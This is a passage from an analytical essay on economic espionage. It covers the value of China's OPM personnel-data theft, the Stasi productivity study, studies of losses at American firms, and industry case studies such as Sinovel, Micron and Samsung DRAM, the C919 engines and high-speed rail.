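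Former CIA employees disagreed about how much the breach had changed. Gail Helt, a former China analyst, described the reaction as terror, but Duyane Norman, a former senior officer, said the breach only confirmed threats the agency already knew about. The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority wrote that the damage to US intelligence "will never be truly known", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. That may well be right, because both governments would have reasons to keep quiet about a successful Chinese operation.

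### Personal data are easier to absorb than blueprints

A spy service can use personnel records without a factory, special materials or decades of experience making engines. It still has to clean the data, translate some of it and match names across databases, but computers do most of this work well.

Comparing each of the 21.5 million background records with each of 145 million Equifax records would require about 3 quadrillion comparisons, which would take about a century at a million comparisons a second. If an analyst first sorts both lists by Social Security number, an ordinary computer can match them in less than a day.

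The results also don't have to be perfect. Unlike a copied fighter, a list of suspected spies would still be very valuable if one name in ten were wrong. This tolerance for error is probably the biggest difference from the weapons Gilli and Gilli studied.

China did need to build some of the capacity to use what it stole. A former senior official at the National Security Agency told Foreign Policy that between about 2010 and 2012, Chinese agencies went from only stealing huge datasets to also sifting them quickly. American officials also noticed that China was placing intelligence facilities near language and data-processing centres.

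More computing power should make the same files more useful. In 2015, analysts searching millions of interview notes had to rely mostly on keywords. Language models can now read such notes and pick out people with, say, money problems and relatives in China. Lin (2026) warned a congressional commission in *Taking a Bigger Byte* that China could combine contacts, travel patterns and signs of financial stress into "targeting packages" for surveillance and recruitment. Lin, who runs a cyber company and wants more American operations against Chinese hackers, noted that data brokers already sell useful information on US service members. That makes his warning more plausible, but it also means China could have bought some of this kind of information legally.

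Even with computers to search the records, a spy service is limited by how many people it has who can choose whom to approach, win their trust and avoid being caught. A search that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would produce 21,500 false leads from the background records alone.

### How long do the records stay useful?

Fingerprints can identify a person for life, while passwords and addresses go out of date within years. If a border check scans the fingerprints of a CIA officer travelling under a false name, and the local police share the scan with China, a match with the OPM files could reveal the officer's real name. OPM said in 2015 that experts thought the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited, but that this could change as technology evolved.

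Life histories also stay useful for a long time. An employee who was 25 in 2015 could still be in government in 2055, probably in a more senior job. If 5% of the employees still in government leave each year, about 60% of those in the files will still be there after ten years and 36% after twenty.

Looking for missing files loses accuracy much faster, because diplomats hired after the theft have no file in the stolen data either. In the invented embassy, the same 5% turnover would leave about 77 of the 180 real diplomats without a file after ten years. Only about a fifth of the people without files would then be spies, compared with two thirds at the start. An analyst could partly correct for this by looking only at older diplomats.

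Newer thefts could update the old OPM records. Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026) reports that intruders had access to files at the Pentagon's personnel data centre from October 2025 to July 2026. The breach exposed data on 2.76 million living people, including some military job specialties. The Pentagon has not said who the intruders were or whether they copied the files.

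In September 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data on almost all FBI agents. Some of the records name people who work on Chinese spies, according to Gulf News' *FBI data breach puts agents and families at risk*. Sherman (2026) warned in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* that a foreign state could steal the data from the hackers. There is no public evidence that China has either dataset, but if it obtained them, it could look up what people in the OPM files are doing now.

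The stolen data outlasts the identity protection given to victims. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OPM breach victims could get identity protection for life* that federal coverage was due to end on 30 September 2026, although lawmakers had proposed extending it for life. Credit monitoring wouldn't have stopped a foreign spy service from using the files anyway.

### Could the files help China steal technology?

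Personnel records could indirectly help close a technology gap by leading a spy service to insiders at foreign companies. Employees of defence contractors fill in the same background forms as government officials. An analyst could search these forms for engineers who had worked on a particular engine, had debts and had family in China, then pass their names to a recruiter. The OPM files would be much less useful for finding insiders at ordinary commercial firms, where most employees never needed a clearance.

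No public case shows that China found a corporate insider this way. The Cipher Brief connects the mass thefts to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, but doesn't show that anyone used stolen personal data to find him. Google hired Ding in 2019, four years after OPM announced the breach.

The case of Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, comes closer. According to US prosecutors, an officer of the Ministry of State Security's Jiangsu branch had Ji collect information on eight possible recruits, several of whom worked for defence contractors. A jury convicted Ji in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent. The case shows that Chinese intelligence uses personal data to look for people with access to technology.

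But Ji bought the information from ordinary background-check websites in 2015, after intruders had copied the OPM records. Some of the eight were probably in those records. The Jiangsu officer may have wanted newer details, or Ji's task may have been partly a test. The officer may also have had no access to the OPM files, in which case secrecy kept the stolen data from someone who could have used it.

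## Does the statistical evidence show that espionage pays?

Economists have tried to find out whether espionage usually benefits the country doing it by comparing many industries or companies, since individual cases such as the F-35 and Westinghouse can't show this. One study measures what East Germany gained by stealing Western technology during the Cold War, and another measures what American companies lost to foreign spies, mostly in cases linked to China.

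### What the Stasi collected

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept an electronic register of the technical information that its informants in the West sent home. The register survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much the thefts helped East German industry. An earlier version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and method in detail.

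The register lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Stasi staff described each one with a few keywords, such as "optics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. This matched about 80% of the items to at least one industry. About two thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied the material. The median informant delivered four items, and the busiest, at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

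East German companies could also ask the Stasi for what they needed. In November 1986 the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered both in 1988. The Stasi had a branch office inside the company. This was a much more direct process than the one Cheung and colleagues suggested for China's defence researchers, whose requests apparently went through several offices.

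### Did the productivity gap shrink?

Glitz and Meyersson estimated total factor productivity (TFP) for each industry in both parts of Germany. They then tested whether the West's lead shrank more in industries where East Germany had recently received more stolen information. For each industry and period, their equation is roughly:

change in ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y) + η(P_W − P_E) − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + λ + π + ε

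A_W and A_E are TFP in West and East Germany, and the left side is the change in the logarithm of their ratio over the next three years. S is the number of stolen items that arrived in the previous three years, and Y is the East German industry's output in millions of euros. P_W and P_E are patent applications relative to output, which stand in for each side's own research. The term with θ allows for faster catch-up in industries that are further behind. λ and π account for lasting differences between industries and for events that affect all industries at once, and ε is everything else.

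If espionage narrows the gap, ρ should be negative. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 estimate was −0.049. The average industry received about 1.5 items per million euros of output, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so an industry one standard deviation above the average received almost twice as much. Over three years, its gap narrowed by about 6.9 percentage points more than the average industry's (0.049 × 1.4 ≈ 0.069). ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) gives the published version's figure for this effect as 7.3 points.

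However, the benefit from any one batch of stolen files fades quickly. The estimate of θ is 0.589, so about 59% of any unusual lead or lag disappears within three years. By this estimate, only about 7% of a head start would be left after nine years, and a country would have to continue stealing to maintain the benefit.

### Was espionage the cause?

The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random. If it sent more spies to industries that the East German government was also favouring with investment, those industries might have caught up without the spying. Espionage could also look less useful than it was, because when West German companies invented more, there was more to steal but the gap also widened.

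To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson used instruments, which are sources of variation in the stolen information that shouldn't affect productivity in any other way. The first relies on informants who were already active in 1970. An informant who had trained as a chemist couldn't easily move to an electronics company, so the placement of these informants can't reflect what the government wanted ten years later. The second relies on productive informants who stopped reporting, for example because they retired or lost their jobs. An industry that lost such an informant received less information for reasons that probably had little to do with East German planning.

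The two instruments gave estimates of −0.066 and −0.121. Both are larger effects than the simple regression found, although the differences could be due to chance. The second estimate may be too large. Some informants probably stopped because West German investigators were closing in on them. If investigators paid most attention to industries that were about to advance quickly, the gap would have widened there for reasons other than the lost information. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that investigators focused on those industries.

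They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. East Germany didn't share its stolen files with France or Japan, so the amount it stole shouldn't predict how fast French or Japanese industries caught up with West German ones. In 18 other countries, they found no reliable sign that it did. But the test can't rule out an effect as large as East Germany's. The combined estimate for the 18 countries is −0.015, and its margin of error includes −0.038, the comparable estimate for East Germany.

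The study also covers only 16 industries, and its three-year periods overlap, so its 240 observations aren't fully independent. Still, the result doesn't depend on one industry, since leaving out computers and electronics only shrinks the estimate from −0.049 to −0.043. The evidence seems stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Most of the files were probably useless

From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many of the items. They rated fewer than 3% of the graded items "very valuable", and those items explain most of the gains. Their estimated effect per item was about 80 times the average for all items. The next grade down, which covered about a quarter of graded items, had no clear effect. Items that the evaluators considered poor also seemed to help somewhat. But the gains were concentrated enough that the number of terabytes stolen is a bad measure of how much a theft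 is worth.

The gains were also much larger in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, each unit of stolen information had about six times the effect it had in the third quarter. Where the gap was largest, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits both the argument about absorptive capacity and Gilli and Gilli's suggestion that foreign data helps most when a country is "almost there".

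Espionage apparently replaced some of East Germany's own research. An industry that received one standard deviation more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, a drop equal to about half the average East German rate. This estimate is less certain than the main result. Fewer patents aren't necessarily bad, because a country saves money when it doesn't reinvent what it has stolen. But its engineers also get less practice at inventing, which matters more as they approach the frontier and have less left to copy.

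### How far behind would East Germany have been?

Glitz and Meyersson seem to give conflicting estimates of the total effect in different versions of their study. In 2017 they wrote that the average gap in 1989 would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. In 2020 they wrote that the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower without it.

Part of the difference comes from the units. The 6.3% is how much higher the West-to-East ratio would have been, calculated from an increase of 0.061 in its logarithm. Equivalently, the East-to-West ratio would have been 5.9% lower, which can be compared directly with the 13.3%. The rest of the difference is a real change, as the estimate more than doubled between the two versions. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises another version, with a gap 9.5% bigger.

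The working paper also lets us convert these percentages into levels. West German TFP was 189% higher than East German TFP in 1989, so East Germany was at 100/289, or 34.6%, of the West German level. The table applies each estimate to that figure.

| Version | Result as stated | East-to-West ratio without espionage | East German TFP without espionage, as a share of West German |
|---|---|---|---|
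| Working paper, June 2017 | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger | 5.9% lower | 32.6% |
| Version summarised by the Barcelona School of Economics | Gap 9.5% bigger | 8.7% lower | 31.6% |
| Published article, 2020 | Ratio 13.3% lower | 13.3% lower | 30.0% |

After two decades of one of the most successful espionage campaigns on record, East Germany was at about 35% of the West German level, rather than the 30–33% expected without espionage. Espionage had closed about 3–7% of the gap that would otherwise have existed. The exact levels depend on how East German marks are converted into euros, but the conversion doesn't affect the regression, which uses changes.

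Summaries of the article state the result in different ways. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports that espionage kept East German productivity about 15% higher, relative to West Germany. That is equivalent to a 13.3% fall without espionage, since 1/0.867 is about 1.15. ITIF writes that the difference between the two economies would have been more than 13% larger, which confuses the ratio of their productivity with the gap between them.

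The estimate could have doubled even though the main regression barely changed, because the total also depends on how the simulation works. If an industry receives the same amount of stolen information in every period, the benefit levels off at about ρ × (S/Y) ÷ θ. The main 2017 estimates give 0.049 × 1.52 ÷ 0.589 ≈ 0.126, or an East-to-West ratio about 12% lower without espionage. But the 2017 simulation used a separate regression for East German growth alone, with estimates of 0.027 and 0.498, which give about 8%. Adding the assumption that East German companies would have done more research of their own without stolen files lowered the figure to 5.9%. Each of these choices is defensible, so the published 13.3% is less precise than it looks.

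Espionage mattered more in electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its efforts and delivered the most stolen information. East German productivity in the industry still fell from 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989, but without espionage it would have fallen to about 15%.

### Was it a success or a failure?

In a 2008 book that Glitz and Meyersson discuss, the historian Kristie Macrakis used the Stasi's files and concluded that its technical espionage ultimately failed. She argued that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into stealing. The one-megabit chip fits her account, since East Germany presented samples in 1988 but hadn't begun mass production when the Wall fell a year later.

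Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage reduced East Germany's own research, but they consider the programme a success when they count all the stolen information. They and Macrakis were partly answering different questions. Macrakis asked whether espionage gave East Germany a strong high-technology industry, which it clearly didn't, while Glitz and Meyersson asked whether East German industry was more productive than it would have been without the thefts.

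The espionage was also cheap. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch told a parliamentary committee that the branch's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. The Stasi put the yearly benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 estimate was 4.6 billion euros for 1988, and the American Economic Association puts the published version's estimate at about 10 billion euros a year. Spy agencies usually have reasons to exaggerate their usefulness, yet the Stasi's own figure was the lowest. But the operating budget probably leaves out much of the cost, including spending on the engineers who had to study the files and the factories that had to use them.

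The implications for China are less clear. The Barcelona School of Economics points out that East Germany had a planned economy, faced a strict trade embargo and relied on human informants. An informant who was an engineer also knew better than most hackers which files to take. China had many legal sources of foreign technology that East Germany lacked, so it may have needed stolen files less. But Chinese companies also had more money, better equipment and customers worldwide, so they could probably do more with a good file. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage helped about as much in industries that imported more as in those that imported less. This weakens the argument that theft matters only when trade is closed, though most East German industries imported little compared with those in modern China.

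### What happened to American victims

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied the firms that spies targeted. They searched court records, government announcements, news reports and security companies' publications for espionage against American firms, and found 164 attempts, 129 of which they attributed to China. The secrets reached the intended recipient in 126 of the 164 attempts, and the other 38 failed.

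Their data covers thefts of business information as well as technology. In one case, a manager at a Chinese plant of the American company Orbit Irrigation gave the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. They left out cases in which the thieves took only customer data, such as passwords.

Kao and Tadepalli compared each victim with other companies in the same industry and year, before and after the espionage began. Victims' revenue fell by about 40% within five years. Their research spending fell by about as much, though more gradually, and that estimate is less certain. These declines are relative to similar companies, so if a victim's revenue grew by 20% while its competitors' revenue doubled, that would count as a 40% fall.

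Companies that attract spies may differ from their competitors in ways that affect their later sales, so the failed attempts are an important check. In one of them, David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, copied its secrets onto a thumb drive before taking a job with a Japanese paint company in Shanghai, but he was arrested before he could deliver them. Companies like Valspar didn't decline, which makes it more likely that theft caused the losses at companies where the spies succeeded. Kao and Tadepalli could also show that the difference in revenue between successful and failed attempts was unlikely to be due to chance, but they couldn't show this for research spending.

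This is a good test, but it can't settle the question. Companies with weak security may also have weak management, which would lead them both to lose more secrets and to sell less afterwards. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge this, though they found no significant differences between the two groups before the espionage. The method of theft may also differ between the groups. The FBI can arrest an employee carrying a thumb drive at the airport, but a failed intrusion often leaves nothing to announce. So the failed cases may mostly involve insiders, while the successful ones also include long hacking campaigns against companies that had other problems.

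The effect is also surprisingly large. Many victims were large companies with many products, and in over half of the cases the victim was one of the three largest listed firms in its industry. It is hard to see how such a company could lose 40% of its revenue because one process or design leaked. The losses were concentrated in cases where the victim claimed high damages, which makes sense if some secrets were essential. They were also largest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where Kao and Tadepalli think a stolen secret may stay valuable for longer because the technology changes slowly.

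Executives at the victim companies showed little sign of reacting to the theft. Kao and Tadepalli used a language model to look for changes in how victims talked to investors on earnings calls. They tested more than 16,000 features and found only two differences between victims of successful and failed espionage, both trivial matters of style. Victims also kept collaborating with inventors in China and hiring Chinese graduates. Managers may have been hiding bad news or may have been too confident in their lead. But one would expect more of them to react if theft had cost their companies two fifths of their revenue, which is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller.

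Kao and Tadepalli recorded which cases were mainly cyber incidents, but their main estimates combine these with insider theft. The 40% estimate therefore applies to economic espionage in general, and the effect of hacking alone could be larger or smaller.

### Where did the lost sales go?

If Chinese companies had taken over the victims' markets, Chinese exports should have risen as American exports fell. Kao and Tadepalli found that US exports fell by about 40% over ten years in industries where China had successfully stolen secrets. A draft from a few months earlier put the fall at 60%, so this estimate also depends on how the analysis is done. Chinese exports in the same industries fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. Total world exports in these industries fell by about 10%.

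Taken at face value, the results suggest that Chinese espionage harmed American industry without helping China's. American exports didn't fall in industries where China tried and failed to steal secrets, which supports the idea that successful theft caused the decline elsewhere. The result for China is less certain, because Chinese exports rose in those same industries even though nothing had been stolen. China was probably already expanding in many of the industries its spies targeted.

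Kao and Tadepalli infer that, without the thefts, Chinese exports would also have risen in the industries where espionage succeeded, so the true effect of theft on those exports may be even more negative. By this reasoning, if Chinese exports grew by 30% after failed attempts and not at all after successful ones, successful espionage would seem to have made exports 23% lower than they would otherwise have been. Theft could have this effect if companies that received stolen files stopped doing their own research, as in East Germany, but it seems more likely that the two groups of industries differed in other ways. The comparison is also less reliable because only 26 of the Chinese attempts failed, and about a third of the product categories in the failed group also appear in the successful group.

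Export figures also leave out what Chinese companies sold at home. If a company used a stolen process to make a chemical that China used to import, its sales would rise and a technology gap might narrow, but Chinese exports wouldn't change. Kao and Tadepalli point out this limitation. They also found that victims' sales to China fell, as one would expect if Chinese products were replacing American ones, but the victims lost sales in the United States too. The problem is especially serious for the industries that matter most to the Chinese government. China builds most of its reactors and nearly all of its stealth fighters for its own use.

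Looking directly at the companies that received the secrets would be better, but their identity is usually unknown. Only 27 cases involved a suspected company with publicly traded shares. In others, the recipient was a start-up, a university or a government agency that might have passed the files to anyone.

### The thefts that nobody found

Both studies include only thefts that somebody recorded. This is a minor problem for the Stasi study, because the Stasi itself recorded what it stole. It is a much larger problem for Kao and Tadepalli, who could include a theft only if somebody detected it and made it public, so the best spies are the least likely to appear in their data.

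The bias could go in either direction. Victims may be more likely to notice a theft that greatly reduces their sales, in which case the average effect of a theft is smaller than 40%. But some of the companies in the comparison group had probably lost secrets too without knowing it. If those thefts also reduced sales, the comparison understates the known victims' losses.

The cases also reflect what American authorities were looking for. Kao and Tadepalli cite research finding that the share of defendants under the Economic Espionage Act, the main US law against such thefts, who were of Chinese descent rose from 17% between 1997 and 2008 to 52% between 2009 and 2015. China's thefts probably increased, but so did prosecutors' attention to them. The 79% of cases attributed to China is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of all espionage. Kao and Tadepalli also warn against using their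 results to calculate the total cost to the United States.

### How the large loss estimates were made

National loss estimates are much less careful than either study. In 2013 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property (the IP Commission), a private group, put US losses at over $300 billion a year, comparable to all American exports to Asia. An FBI article from the same year, which Glitz and Meyersson cite, put losses from industrial espionage at about $19 billion. The IP Commission's figure covered more kinds of theft, including pirated software and counterfeit goods, but this can't explain most of the sixteenfold difference.

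The Commission's 2017 update gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion. Trade secrets made up 80% to 90% of that, or $180 billion to $540 billion. The trade secret figures are 1% and 3% of an $18 trillion economy. Those percentages came from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and the organisation CREATe.org, which looked at the size of other illicit activities, such as corruption and tax evasion, and assumed that trade secret theft might be about as large, so the Commission's figures do not come from adding up the value of stolen secrets.

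The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a similar approach in work with McAfee, a security company that sold protection against the threat being measured. Their 2013 report compared cybercrime with the costs of car crashes and of theft by employees and customers, on the theory that societies tolerate such losses up to about 1–2% of national income. It put the US cost at $24 billion to $120 billion a year. In 2018 they estimated that cybercrime cost the world close to $600 billion, at least a quarter of it from intellectual property theft. The total also included bank fraud, ransom payments and spending on security, so it's a mistake to cite the whole amount as the cost of espionage, let alone of Chinese espionage.

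Other estimates start with surveys, which can give very unstable results. If researchers survey 1,000 companies to represent a million, each answer counts a thousand times, so a single company that claims to have lost $50 million would add $50 billion to the national total. Companies also value secrets differently. One may report what it spent on research, while another reports all the sales it had hoped to make.

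### A victim's loss is not the thief's gain

Even a perfect estimate of American losses wouldn't measure what China gained. Suppose an American company makes a part for $70 and sells a million of them a year at $100 each. A Chinese competitor steals the process, makes the part for the same $70 and takes the whole market by charging $80. The American company loses $100 million a year in revenue but only $30 million in profit. The competitor earns $10 million a year, and the customers, some of whom may be American, save $20 million.

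In this example, the value of the trade also falls from $100 million to $80 million, although the number of parts stays the same. Lower prices might explain some of the fall in world exports that Kao and Tadepalli found. If so, part of the apparent loss was money that buyers saved.

A thief can also gain without hurting the victim. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage raised productivity growth in East Germany but had no measurable effect on it in West Germany, because companies in the two countries mostly sold to different customers.

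*Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report by Hosuk Lee-Makiyama that relied heavily on the Stasi study and estimated that cyber theft costs the European Union up to €60 billion in lost growth and 289,000 jobs. This use of the study is especially questionable because the study measured how much the thief gained, in a case where the victim's productivity growth didn't measurably suffer.

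## In which industries did China catch up, and what part did theft play?

The statistical studies average over many thefts, so they can't explain why China leads the world in batteries but still buys the engines for its main airliner. Comparing individual industries is less precise, but it shows what China had besides stolen secrets. Thieves took important secrets about wind turbines, memory chips and airliner engines. In high-speed rail and electric-vehicle batteries, China relied mainly on licences, purchases, subsidies and scale. China remains far behind in the most advanced chip-making machines despite decades of effort. Like the study of American victims, this comparison leaves out undiscovered thefts.

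### Wind turbines

In 2010 Sinovel was China's largest maker of wind turbines. AMSC, an American company formerly named American Superconductor, sold it the software that regulates the flow of electricity from turbine to grid. By March 2011 Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets*, Sinovel then stole the software instead of paying. Two of its managers recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March Karabasevic secretly downloaded source code from a company computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt.

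Sinovel had few of the usual problems with stolen designs because it already made turbines that ran on AMSC's software and had hired someone who understood the code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* describes how Sinovel compiled software from the stolen code and copied it into several turbines in Massachusetts. The turbines' American builders helped the investigators, and a jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. Very few other cases link a stolen secret to a working product.

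The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. Sinovel paid the maximum fine of $1.5 million and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss. AMSC also cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Some of this damage came from losing Sinovel, its largest customer, and would also have happened if Sinovel had switched to another legitimate supplier. But Sinovel could hardly have left so abruptly without the stolen code.

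The theft did not make Sinovel a lasting success. Its sales collapsed in the following years, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020. Other Chinese companies took its place, and according to BloombergNEF, the four companies that installed the most wind capacity worldwide in 2024 were all Chinese. One of them, Goldwind, had licensed German designs and bought a majority of the German turbine designer Vensys in 2008. The Chinese government also required wind farms to use mostly local equipment for several years. The stolen software explains very little of the Chinese manufacturers' lead, which is smaller than their market share suggests because they still sell most of their turbines at home.

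### Memory chips

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, planned to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, using technology that the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC would develop. Several engineers moved to UMC from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, the largest American memory maker, and took Micron's files with them. US prosecutors charged UMC and Jinhua in 2018, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine.

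Jinhua was acquitted at trial in February 2024, when a judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports. Micron had sued UMC and Jinhua in 2017 and announced a global settlement in December 2023, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. UMC admitted a theft, but no court has found that Jinhua, the Chinese company, took part in it.

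Jinhua also gained little from its partnership with UMC. The US government restricted exports to Jinhua in October 2018, and American equipment makers withdrew their staff before it could begin mass production. Without machines and people to maintain them, it could not have made much use of Micron's secrets even if it had them.

CXMT, another DRAM maker, based in Hefei, did much better. It legally bought a collection of technical knowledge from the remains of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT has said the collection held about 2.8 terabytes of data in more than ten million documents. The company also had state investors, foreign machines, and engineers from Taiwan and South Korea.

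Some of the South Korean engineers allegedly brought secrets with them. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung employees. They said that before one researcher left for CXMT, he copied information on about 600 manufacturing steps by hand into 12 pages of a notebook. If this is true, he carried out one of the most valuable thefts in the industry without hacking, and the text he took amounted to less than a megabyte.

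A list of steps would be very useful to CXMT because making DRAM involves hundreds of operations in a fixed order, and an error in one step may not show up until the finished chip fails. Someone who knows the settings that work can skip many failed batches, and the former Samsung engineers at CXMT could adapt those settings to CXMT's machines.

Prosecutors say the theft helped CXMT become the first Chinese company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM, in 2023. The date depends on how that class is defined, since some people would include the process CXMT was already using in 2019, which it called 19-nanometre. By early 2025, analysts at TechInsights thought CXMT was about three years behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Theft probably contributed more here than in wind power, but its share is hard to estimate because the Qimonda files and the foreign machines also helped.

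### Airliner engines

Airliner engines are the best test of what hacking can do, because the intrusions lasted for years and China had an obvious use for the data. In December 2009 the state-owned aircraft maker COMAC chose CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric (GE) and the French company Safran, to supply engines for its C919 airliner. The next month, hackers began trying to steal the engine's technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, they worked for the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, and a Chinese state-owned company was then developing a comparable engine.

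The indictment describes how they combined hacking with help from insiders. The hackers first broke into Capstone Turbine, a manufacturer in Los Angeles, and used its website to infect visitors' computers. They also targeted companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. In January 2014 an employee in the French company's Suzhou office infected one of its computers with malware that an intelligence officer had given him. When foreign police warned the company a month later, the office's head of IT security tipped off the intruders, who deleted a domain that could have exposed them. The campaign lasted until at least May 2015.

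The defendants in that indictment have not stood trial, but a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the ministry. The trial showed that he had recruited the insiders in Suzhou and directed the planting of malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. He also tried to obtain GE's composite fan technology by inviting one of its engineers to lecture in China. The FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence, and Xu received only a two-page document before Belgian police arrested him in 2018. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

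Xu's interest in the fan in 2017 suggests that the earlier intrusions had not supplied everything China needed. The case also gives some evidence that the thieves were in contact with the people who would use the data. US prosecutors described "full coordination" between the ministry and Chinese aviation organisations. The security firm CrowdStrike believed that state-owned companies helped identify gaps for the intelligence services to fill, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China’s new airliner*. Targeting known gaps in this way would work much better than sending hackers to copy whatever they could find.

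CrowdStrike also thought the thefts had helped the makers of the CJ-1000AX, the Chinese engine for the C919. It pointed to several similarities with CFM's LEAP-1C, SecurityWeek reported. But both engines are built for the C919, so they need similar thrust, have to fit in the same space, and would look alike even without theft. Similar internal parts or manufacturing methods would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine those.

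The stolen data has not yet given China an engine that airlines can use on the C919. The LEAP-1C was certified in 2016. Its Chinese rival, now called the CJ-1000A, has completed most of its certification tests. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) reports hopes of approval in 2027 or 2028, which would be 11 or 12 years after the LEAP-1C's certification and at least 12 years after the intrusions ended. The developers want the CJ-1000A to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but nobody can verify whether it does until airlines fly it.

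Even after approval, the new engine could not enter service until engineers had tested how it affects the C919's structure, wings and flight controls, because regulators treat an engine change as a major redesign. Regulators would also have to check the quality of mass production. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919* describes photographs that appear to show the engine on a Y-20 military transport, so flight tests may have begun, although the manufacturer has not confirmed this.

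COMAC depends on engines that Washington can withhold, and the Trump administration suspended their export for several weeks in 2025. COMAC now needs American approval for each engine, and finished airframes without engines are waiting outside its Shanghai factory, according to a source in Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026). The source expected about 15 C919 deliveries in 2026, against a target of 28. Airbus delivered 607 aircraft of the competing A320 family in 2025. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes the slowdown to restricted access to Western avionics as well as engines.

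China has done better with the rest of the aircraft. European test pilots found no major hardware risks in the C919, according to sources cited in Chen's (2026) *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, but Europe had not said when it might certify the aircraft. Each C919 flew an average of 3.2 times a day in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 3.7 for the A320, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*. Chinese companies had gained experience legally by making parts for Boeing's 787, and Cheung and colleagues connect that work to the development of the C919.

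### High-speed rail

China got its high-speed trains by paying foreign companies to teach its manufacturers how to build them. In 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited bids for trains that could run at 200 km/h. Foreign companies could bid only with a Chinese partner and had to transfer technology to it. Because the ministry controlled almost all train orders in the country, it could make the bidders compete against each other. Siemens lost the first round after asking for too much, then cut its price and won a contract the following year.

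The order from a group led by Japan's Kawasaki shows how the transfer worked. Of 60 trains, the Japanese side built three in Japan and supplied six as kits, and the Chinese partner built the other 51. Chinese workers could make mistakes on the early trains, ask the foreign engineers about them and correct them on later ones. Under the Spey engine deal of 1975, by contrast, China planned to assemble only ten engines. China had also built experimental high-speed trains of its own in the 1990s and early 2000s, so its engineers already had some experience.

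Kawasaki later accused its Chinese partner of applying for patents abroad on adapted Japanese technology as if it were the partner's own. The Chinese side replied that it had redesigned the trains. Kawasaki had knowingly handed over the technology, and the dispute was about how far the licence extended.

China now leads in high-speed rail. Its network passed 50,000 km at the end of 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. Its Fuxing trains run at 350 km/h, faster than regular services in Japan or France, and engineers are testing a successor for 400 km/h. China has also exported a complete line to Indonesia. Chinese manufacturers still buy some specialised parts abroad, but they no longer trail foreign companies in building complete trains.

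### Electric-vehicle batteries

Japanese and South Korean companies led the lithium-ion battery industry when China entered it. CATL, now the largest manufacturer, grew out of ATL, a maker of phone batteries that had licensed a design from Bell Labs in the United States. The batteries tended to swell, and ATL's engineers had to fix this before the company could sell them. The Japanese company TDK bought ATL in 2005, and ATL's Chinese founders set up CATL in 2011 to make batteries for vehicles. BYD entered the industry in the 1990s and used cheap labour instead of expensive Japanese machines.

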